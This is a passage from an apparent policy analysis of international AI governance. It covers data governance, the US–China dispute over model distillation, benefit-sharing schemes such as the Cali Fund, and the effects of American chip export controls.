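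Verhulst and Schüür argue in *Toward AI Governance That Works* that most of the international agenda deals with what AI systems produce and neglects how people collect, share and look after the data. They think countries will struggle to protect fundamental rights or distribute the benefits of AI fairly unless they combine governance of AI outputs with governance of data. This is persuasive for privacy, since a rule about outputs comes too late for someone whose medical record is already in the training set.

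Shared training data is a less persuasive reason for cooperation on dangerous capabilities. Researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute showed in 2025 that filtering texts on biological threats out of the training data leaves a model with little such knowledge, even after considerable further training by someone trying to restore it. But filtering works for harmful facts found in a limited set of documents. A model learns to break into computers largely from the same code it needs to learn to write software, and no developer will leave that code out. Developers can filter their own data without a treaty, but a treaty would still matter because a less careful developer abroad can leave the same texts in.

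### Data that nobody can take back

Any rule made now would come after most of the training data has already been copied. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found that LAION-5B included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version eight months later, with 2,236 links removed. It could not recall the copies that others had already downloaded or change the models they had trained. Removing the influence of particular examples from a finished model is also difficult, and the only certain method is to retrain it without them.

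Governments do have some power here. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete both pictures it had kept improperly and the algorithms it had developed with them. Such an order works against a company within the regulator's reach, but not against an open-weight model, because people in dozens of countries may have copies.

Synthetic data also poses a problem for a system of joint rules, because a developer who dislikes the terms for a particular source can often replace it with text written by a model. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and discard the bad ones. It works much less well for languages that models write badly, such as Fijian. Experiments published in *Nature* in 2024 also showed that models gradually lose rare content if each generation trains only on the output of the previous one, although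 keeping human text in the mix largely prevents this. Developers therefore still need some human writing, even though they can do without most individual sources.

Synthetic text also makes the origins of training data harder to trace. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl with programs that detect AI writing. They estimated the programs' false-alarm rate from pages dating from before 2022, when such writing was rare, and corrected for it. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, and this was rising by 8 percentage points a year. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% on the most central ones. If an American model wrote the text on a Bulgarian hotel's website, an audit by web address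 would still count the page as Bulgarian, and a scheme that paid countries for their text would pay Bulgaria for it.

### Distillation as a dispute between states

Synthetic data can also create a new dependence on the owner of the model that generates it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and the strongest models are mostly American. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to build competing models, and Anthropic's require permission to do so.

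On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of breaking such terms on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams and used a grey market of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, to get around limits on access from China. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its scale here, the evasion and its central place in the companies' strategy.

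China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry's response was milder. Its spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance and called for more cooperation between the two countries, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026).

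Chen and Li complain that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies do give long lists of the models involved, but some of their dates do not match the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after the original R1 and V3. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates of V3, but that would have been after the period the agencies give.

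The evidence that distillation is common in China is stronger. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to improve a model from Alibaba. The university published this work openly in 2024, so it isn't evidence about the secret campaigns, but it shows that a small dataset can be enough to improve a model. Even 10 billion tokens would be only about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

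Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and model design. Distillation saves compute because a developer can reuse an answer many times after spending a lot of compute to produce it once. It can therefore ease the pressure from chip controls, though developers still need chips to train and run the student model.

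The answers of a leading model come closer to a chokepoint than any other kind of data, because a few companies produce them and can close a customer's account. But a company first has to identify the accounts being used to copy its model. The agencies advise companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share information with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Copying is difficult to detect when a few billion tokens are spread over many accounts. By comparison, users of OpenRouter ran 14.7 trillion tokens through a single Chinese model in one week, according to Chen and Li. A company that notices the copying too late cannot get the answers back.

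The United States would therefore gain from Chinese help in enforcing its companies' terms, and has asked for some. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft, according to an American official, but made no concrete commitment. An agreement would have to define when distillation becomes theft. This is difficult because copyright law in many countries does not protect text without a human author, which would leave the American companies' complaint resting mainly on their contracts. These companies also trained their own models on a great deal of writing without the owners' permission, which makes it awkward for Washington to ask for a general rule against training models on other people's text.

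### Contribution and the claim to a say

Of the three inputs, data best fits the Advisory Body's phrase "globally sourced". Nwatu and colleagues found that 158 countries are each clearly represented in at least one data set, far more than help make AI chips. Because supplying data gives countries so little leverage, most of them have to base their claim to a say in AI governance on fairness.

The audits make that claim less useful to the UN. If countries had a say in proportion to the text they supply, Germany alone would have about seven times as much say as all of Africa, judging by web addresses. The Advisory Body wanted to bring in the countries that other initiatives had left out, but giving countries influence based on their contributions would mostly favour those already included.

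An advocate could instead base the argument on how hard a contribution is to replace. A developer can find other English text if one source refuses, but only speakers of Fijian can supply good Fijian, however little of it there is. That gives small language communities a real claim to set terms for the use of their language and to be paid for it. The claim does not easily extend to other subjects, such as how much compute an American laboratory may use for its next model.

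## What is owed to the countries that supply the inputs

A community whose language is hard to replace can ask developers to pay for it. Miners, data workers and towns that host data centres may have similar claims, and the fairness version of the argument covers them all. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. People in many countries contribute to AI by supplying ore, labelling work, text, or land and power for data centres.
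2. Companies in a few countries take most of the profit and make most of the decisions.
3. Whoever contributes to a joint product deserves a fair part of what comes of it.
4. Therefore the contributors' countries deserve more than they get now.

If countries that supply inputs are owed more, that could mean payment, access to AI and the compute to run it, or a vote on the rules. A country affected by AI could claim any of these without having supplied anything, so the fairness argument matters only where supplying an input strengthens the claim.

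### What suppliers earn

In January 2023 *TIME* reported on Kenyans who had labelled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 of that, or 11 to 16%. Sama said its rate also had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, so OpenAI could easily have afforded to double the wages.

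Pay on online platforms is similar. In 2017, the International Labour Organization (ILO) surveyed people who did small online tasks and found median earnings of $2.16 an hour, counting the unpaid time they spent looking for work. The figure was $1.33 in Africa and $4.70 in North America. Developers now pay far more for expert feedback. The American company Mercor said in 2025 that it paid its contractors, who include doctors and lawyers, more than $85 an hour on average.

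Mining countries also keep a small part of the final value. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the price of bauxite at $65 a tonne and aluminium at $2,335 a tonne at the end of 2023. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about four tonnes of bauxite, so the ore accounts for about 11% of the metal's price. Much of the rest pays for electricity and equipment, but the jobs and the know-how stay with the refiner. Guinea, which supplies most of China's imported bauxite, probably earns nothing for the gallium in it, because buyers price the ore by its aluminium content. At 50 grams per tonne of bauxite and the Chinese price of late 2024, the gallium would be worth $21 per tonne of ore if refineries recovered all of it.

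Governments can correct some of the shortfall themselves. The IMF estimates that countries in sub-Saharan Africa collect only about 40% of the revenue they could get from their natural resources. In 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo raised its royalty on cobalt from 2% to 10% over the mining companies' objections. A country that hosts data centres can likewise tax them, or demand some of their compute as a condition of the permit. It has less bargaining power before construction, when the company can still go to a neighbouring country that asks for less.

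### The market as an answer

An economist might reply that the market already pays suppliers, so a labeller who accepted a wage or a country that sold its ore has no further claim on the product. Whether this is right depends partly on how one measures a contribution.

Lloyd Shapley proposed a standard method in 1953. Imagine that the contributors arrive in random order, and credit each one with the value that its arrival adds. A contributor's fair share is its average credit over all possible orders. Suppose that an AI model needs one chipmaker and text from any one of n interchangeable suppliers, and that the finished model is worth 1. The chipmaker's arrival completes the model unless it comes first. A text supplier completes it only by arriving second, right after the chipmaker. The shares are therefore

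Chipmaker: n / (n + 1)

Each text supplier: 1 / (n × (n + 1))

With ten text suppliers, the chipmaker gets 91% and each supplier gets 0.9%. So a principle that rewards contribution can give replaceable suppliers almost as little as the market does. If the ten suppliers act as one, the chipmaker can no longer replace them, and their combined share rises from 9% to 50%. This gives suppliers a reason to bargain together, although it is too late to do so for text that developers have already copied.

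The market reply is strongest for ore, which a state sells knowingly and can tax. It fails for most text, because developers never asked the writers for a price. Labelling work falls between the two. The workers agreed to their wages, but they had little bargaining power because the work can quickly move to another country. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped operating in Kenya in 2024. A government that raises its standards alone risks losing the work, so the case for international minimum standards is as strong for labelling as for refineries. In 2025 the ILO's member states decided to draft a binding convention on platform work.

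Having supplied something strengthens the claim to payment more than it strengthens the other two. Being affected supports a claim to compensation for harm, such as a mine poisoning a river, but not to a share of the profits.

### Genetic resources and the Cali Fund

Governments have tried to enforce this kind of claim over biological resources. Under the Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, a company that wants a plant or microbe from a member country generally needs that country's consent and must agree to share the benefits. South Africa applies the same principle at home. Since 2019, its rooibos tea industry has owed 1.5% of the farm-gate price to the San and Khoi, who were the first to know the plant's uses.

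The system depends on someone having to collect a physical sample. But laboratories publish gene sequences in open databases, and a company can download a sequence and rebuild the gene without visiting the country it came from. LSE's *A New Era in Global Biodiversity Finance* describes this as separating rights over "wet" resources (physical samples) from rights over "dry" ones (sequence data), and adds that nobody has an adequate method for valuing the dry kind. Web text can similarly be copied and used without going through the people who wrote it.

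The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity responded with the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Companies that use sequence data should pay 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue if they exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half of the money is for indigenous peoples and local communities. Covington's *The Cali Fund and why legal certainty matters for life sciences R&D* (2025) lists AI companies among those invited to contribute. Makowska-Curran's *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (2026) uses data on 21,690 eligible companies to estimate that the fund would raise $3.6 billion a year if they all paid and about $0.9 billion with realistic voluntary uptake.

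By the end of 2025, the Cali Fund had raised $1,000, all from a company called TierraViva AI. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records $7 in interest and a $10 fee, which left $997. The fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) says that one other entity intended to pledge and that the fund had no secretariat of its own because it lacked the money. When the parties met in Yerevan in October 2026, Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) described the fund as still "nearly empty".

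Companies have little reason to pay when payment is voluntary and their competitors pay nothing. In Yerevan, the African Group argued that companies should not decide alone whether to contribute, but Russia insisted that payments were voluntary, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026).

The negotiations over who should receive the money are just as relevant to AI. An expert group's draft formula, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026), would have divided half of the money for countries equally among them and weighted the rest by criteria that included where the genetic resources came from. Makowska-Curran found that giving priority to origin would send nearly half of all the money to wealthy research economies and 6.4% to African states. Paying for text by web address would have a similar effect, as the comparison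 of Germany with Africa showed.

In the Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the president of the Yerevan meeting left origin out of the interim formula for distributing money from a fund created to reward suppliers. Of the half meant for countries, 70% would follow an index of biodiversity, 20% would be shared equally and 10% would depend on income. The money would therefore be distributed mainly by what countries have to conserve, with some allowance for poverty. The fund would pay nothing under this formula until it had collected $150 million.

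### Votes for suppliers

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offers a different basis for sharing. It declares the minerals of the seabed beneath international waters the common heritage of mankind. No country supplies them, so every country has a claim. The International Seabed Authority is supposed to share the proceeds fairly, but by the end of 2025 it had issued contracts only for exploration, so it had no mining profits to share. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law. The same principle would suit the public web better than payment by origin, because it needs no record of who wrote what, but it would give every country a claim whether or not it had supplied anything.

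The Authority does give suppliers a vote. Four of the 36 seats on its council belong to countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. They have seats because seabed mining could lower the price of their exports, so even here suppliers vote because the decision affects them. The coffee agreements went further and gave exporting countries half of all the votes on quotas and prices, divided largely by how much each exported. Based on these precedents, a country that supplies gallium or text could ask for a seat where states make rules about gallium or text, but not for a vote on how a laboratory in California tests its models.

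Advocates base their case for that wider vote on AI's effects on countries. In July 2026 Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In Barbados that November, he said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

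A right to payment does not give a country a vote. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported that in August 2026 more than 70 developing countries were still asking for the parties to review the Cali Fund's founding documents, which UN bodies had signed among themselves. A country can also have a seat in talks but little power. More than half of the written suggestions for the Global Dialogue in Geneva came from Asia and Africa, as Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but the Dialogue cannot make any of them binding.

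### Access, and the sums asked for it

Suppliers have occasionally won access to the products made from an input by withholding it. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later WHO members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers reserve part of their pandemic vaccine production for WHO and pay towards preparedness. Indonesia could bargain because vaccine makers needed each new strain. Few countries have an AI input that gives them similar bargaining power, and those with the least compute and data are usually least able to bargain this way.

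Current proposals are therefore based on need. In his July 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, the United Nations Secretary-General warned that many countries risked becoming "merely consumers of, or resource providers for," AI that others design. He did not conclude that countries providing resources were owed payment. His proposed Global Fund for AI would start with the countries that have the least capacity, whether or not they had provided any resources. With $1 billion to $3 billion, it would help a group of them acquire basic compute, data, skills and a national strategy over two to four years.

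The money would come from governments, foundations and voluntary contributions. Technology platforms could, for example, donate 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower. The report's model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments such as France's made that charge compulsory, and the Cali Fund's experience suggests that this makes a great difference.

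In February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN Geneva (2026). A company of that size would owe more than $300 million a year at the Cali Fund's revenue rate. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and in November it was still a proposal. Other schemes have more money behind them:

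| Scheme | Sum asked | Raised or pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Cali Fund | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, realistically $0.9 billion a year | $1,000 by the end of 2025 |
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | Fund not yet set up in November 2026 |
| Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI | $2.5 billion over five years | $400 million at its launch in February 2025 |

African governments and their partners also resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. The United Nations report cautions that several announcements of this kind did not identify a source of money, and that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from any of them. Creating a fund is easier than keeping it active. Devex's *The problem with zombie funds* counts 163 inactive funds and 113 active ones at the UN office that administers the Cali Fund.

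Even $3 billion, divided among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, would come to only about $33 million each. A country that spent half its share on Nvidia B300 chips could buy around 400, enough to adapt and run existing models for its clinics and schools.

### Sharing without independence

Borrowed compute leaves a country dependent on the lender. The United Nations report suggests that companies could offer services below market rates "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A ministry that builds its systems on free credits from one cloud company may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out. In *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, Li and Mueller (2026) favour shared infrastructure but accept that it can bring "new forms of lock-in". They recommend settling in advance whose law applies, who has physical access and how a country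 can withdraw.

Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues wrote *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* in February 2026 for Think7, the group of think tanks that advises the G7. To address dependence, they want the G7 to guarantee durable access to compute, data and models through binding rights and continuity clauses, so that a provider cannot simply withdraw. They also propose sharing benefits with poorer countries through investment, training and partnerships, and creating a compute cluster that participating states would share for public-interest research. They justify benefit-sharing by the harms and lost opportunities those countries face, not by the inputs those countries supply, and they name no sum. A guarantee would be valuable, as the sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed, but only if it bound the government that ordered the cut-off as well as the company.

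Countries can also pool their resources. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) cites Brazil's support for 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that builds models in African languages and charges for services in local currencies. Pooling gives small countries more control over who uses the computers and at what price, though they still must buy chips from the same few suppliers.

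Aneja and Gupta object to the premise that wider access is good in itself, arguing that this premise hides who profits when a poor country adopts an unreliable technology. A clinic may be better off with another nurse than with a chatbot. This is a reason to let recipients decide how to spend the money, including on things other than AI. Payment would leave them freer to do so than donated compute.

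If a country does want AI, gifts of data sets and open-weight models leave it less dependent on donors than gifts of compute do. It keeps its copies after a donor loses interest, whereas chips wear out and cloud credits expire.

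## Objections from national security and sovereignty

A leading country loses little by donating data or compute, but it could lose much more by accepting common rules, because they would limit how it may use its lead. Critics object that such rules would help rivals catch up, give away leverage, expose secrets, bypass voters and keep states dependent on one another.

### American and Chinese positions

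On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A day later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council that he saw no reason to pause AI development or restrict it through new global bodies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* (2026). At the same session, heads of AI companies called for global cooperation on regulation.

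The Biden administration drew a different conclusion from the same rivalry. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024), who was President Biden's national security adviser, described an age in which countries have to "compete vigorously" and also bring partners together on problems that none can solve alone. The administration held this view while it was tightening its controls on chips for China.

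China has consistently spoken in favour of a UN role. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting guiding principles, according to *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’* (South China Morning Post). Two years later, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) called a consensus on global AI governance urgent. A Chinese position paper of July 2026 proposed a worldwide system for testing large AI models and grading their cybersecurity risks, according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

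Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts even the stance of China's leader, Xi Jinping, with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". But the two governments have been closer on binding rules than their speeches suggest. Before the September meetings, more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, and neither the United States nor China supported them, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, which is weaker than asking for it. China could also gain from a UN process that condemns restrictions on technology, since the main ones are on chips for China.

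### What a leader could lose

An agreement that makes both sides better off can still be a bad deal for the country that is ahead. The United States has about five times as much known compute as China. If common rules let China catch up, Americans might become richer but less secure, because armies and intelligence services use AI too. Chatham House adds that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home.

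The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this concern into a formula in 1988:

U = V − k × (W − V)

Here V is a state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. In the repeated game from earlier, two states that keep a safety rule get 3 points each, so there is no gap between them. A state that breaks the rule gets 5 while its rival gets 0, and under Grieco's formula this is worth 5 + 5k. Cooperation then requires

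δ ≥ (2 + 5k) / (4 + 5k)

The bar is 0.5 when k is 0, as before, 0.69 when k is 0.5, and 0.78 when k is 1. Concern about relative gains therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, but it rules one out only for a state that cares about nothing except the gap.

Concern about falling behind also makes punishment more effective. Suppose a state that breaks the agreement loses 1.5 points a round from lost chips, while the supplier loses nothing. The bar then falls from 0.78 to 0.58 at k = 1, compared with a fall from 0.5 to 0.36 at k = 0. The drop is larger at k = 1 because the state also minds that the penalty puts it behind.

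These calculations are for two equal states, but the United States has five times as much compute as China. A common ceiling on compute would eventually erase that lead, so China would prefer it to a common limit on the yearly growth rate, which would preserve the ratio.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar problems with nuclear missiles. In 1972 they agreed to freeze their launchers for land-based long-range missiles at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. The United States accepted the lower number partly because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Rivals can therefore agree on limits, even unequal ones, while they compete. But the US Congress then asked for equal numbers in future treaties, and because the agreement did not limit warheads, both sides added thousands. An agreement that limited only chips could likewise shift the competition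 to algorithms.

The more a short lead in AI is worth, the more the leading country should fear losing it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, traces the American debate to a disagreement about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If models soon learn to build their successors without human help, a country a few months ahead might gain a decisive advantage, but if the effects are gradual, a rival that is briefly behind can recover.

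Anthropic takes the first possibility seriously, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies in September to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Rhodium Group reads this position as implying that the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too, which makes a case for the tightest possible chip controls. But the same premise supports an agreement equally well, since an agreement would also slow both countries. Controls don't require the United States to trust China, but they do nothing to make Chinese developers careful with the chips they have.

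Wolf (2026), in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, argues that a "technological disarmament pact" between the two countries would make everyone feel more secure. This is persuasive for accidents and for systems that escape control, where one side's loss is no gain for the other, but less so for military uses of AI. Chatham House expects that serious governance may come only after a crisis. There is a precedent from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

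### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

A related objection is that an international agreement could weaken a government's leverage. A government that controls a chokepoint can use it against a rival whenever it chooses. If it commits the chokepoint to an agreement, it may have to keep selling to a rival that follows the rules but threatens it in other ways. On this view, the United States should keep its power over chips for itself. It has done so for four years, and the results are evidence of what that power can achieve.

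In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The first limits covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which performed AI calculations about as fast as the H100 but had slower links. DeepSeek relied on H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

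In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a test, so the H800 needed a licence too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS also restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirement for it to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

The next large step was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled the weights, or parameters, of some AI models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

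This left doubt about whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to acquire Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences. BIS took a year to resolve the doubt, confirming on 31 May 2026 that a 2023 licence requirement still applied to such subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

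Meanwhile, the United States and China had begun to bargain over their controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms those companies own. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that the United States suspended this measure for a year in exchange for China's suspension of its October rare-earth rules.

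The Trump administration then loosened the controls on chips themselves. Since 15 January 2026 BIS has considered exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exporter must show that the chips' total performance will not exceed half of what American customers receive. The rule, in the Federal Register, also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

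A new BIS rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

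BIS measures this compute in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million for a data centre or a group of linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer can rent about 760 of them before the licence requirement applies. That is less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centres at Horinger. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also restricts chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

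This history supports the objection in one respect, because the United States could not have traded its controls for rare earths if an international body had held those controls. But the United States never offered to lift a control in return for safer AI, so the controls gave China no reason to accept limits on AI. The United States has also hesitated to use its leverage when relations with China were at stake. The Singapore company Megaspeed, which rented compute to Chinese customers, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Associated Press reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

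A government that has embargoed chips can still use them as leverage. In the repeated game, promising to resume sales to a state that keeps the rule produces the same payoffs, and the same threshold of 0.36, as threatening to stop sales to a state that breaks it. But the promise has to be credible, and China might doubt it from a government that considers denying China chips valuable in itself.

### Evidence that the controls slowed China

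Chip controls can fail because Chinese companies get the chips anyway or manage without them, and both have happened to some extent. They stockpiled memory, smuggled and rented chips, wrote more efficient software and trained their models on the outputs of American models. The evidence since 2022 therefore comes from controls with large gaps, and nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

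The controls have had their clearest effect on hardware. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* concludes that they made AI development in China more costly and uncertain. Huawei's small output also supports this conclusion, since the company cannot use the best Taiwanese factories or Dutch machines.

Chinese models have kept up with American ones much better than Chinese chips have. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote in July that China's advances had put American AI policy at a crossroads. The British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that month gives some idea of the remaining gap. In the 32-step network attack, the best American models completed an average of 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 completed 17. The institutes also tested the models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome.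 According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the strongest American models gained full control of the program in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The gap would have been smaller with the American models' safeguards switched on. These results also cover only one skill, and compute may not explain the whole gap.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that export controls do not give lasting advantages, and cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that controls hindered innovation at the affected firms. This is weak evidence about AI because the sample is small and a chip firm can innovate faster than before while AI developers still have too few chips.

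The best evidence that chips matter comes from Chinese developers' reactions to the November rule. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new limits on compute could push the release into 2027. These forecasts come from people who may want the rule relaxed. In the same week, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says can match models three or four times its size, so some adaptation has already begun.

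Critics often argue that controls push rivals to build substitutes. Experts quoted in the Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the curbs to reduce China's access to chips now and give Beijing more reason to speed up its own production. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. The looser policy would let Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. The stricter one would close off renting and smuggling and end American sales of H200s.

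| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If strict controls cause Chinese chip production to grow fast when it would otherwise grow slowly, the United States would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 with or without them. Strict controls would then widen the US lead for only a few years before 2030. If China would build chips as fast as it could in any case, strict controls would leave the United States further ahead in 2030, whether Chinese production grows fast or slowly.

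The second assumption is probably closer to the truth. Rhodium Group says Beijing is already trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, and a lack of machines and memory holds Chinese factories back more than a lack of motivation does. The substitution argument therefore weakens the case for controls but doesn't defeat it. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because an agreement that relies on American chips for enforcement will need China to want them well after 2030.

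### Inspectors and secrets

Any agreement on AI needs some way to detect violations, and the secrecy objection is that inspectors would see too much. An AI model, unlike a missile, could be copied and carried out of an inspection. A model of 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes and fits on a hand-sized drive. Anyone who copied the parameters would have the whole product of a very expensive training run. Inspectors could also learn training methods that a rival could use without stealing anything. The same data centre may serve a bank, a university and an intelligence agency, and a map of its networks would help a saboteur.

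Chatham House concludes that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors. The concern about weights is somewhat weaker for China than it looks, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and others publish the weights of many of their models, but it remains strong for unreleased and military models.

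States have rejected inspections on national security grounds before. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system that other members had drafted, partly because it feared inspections would put its biodefence work and its companies' secrets at risk. States that put secrecy first can therefore be left with an agreement that nobody can enforce.

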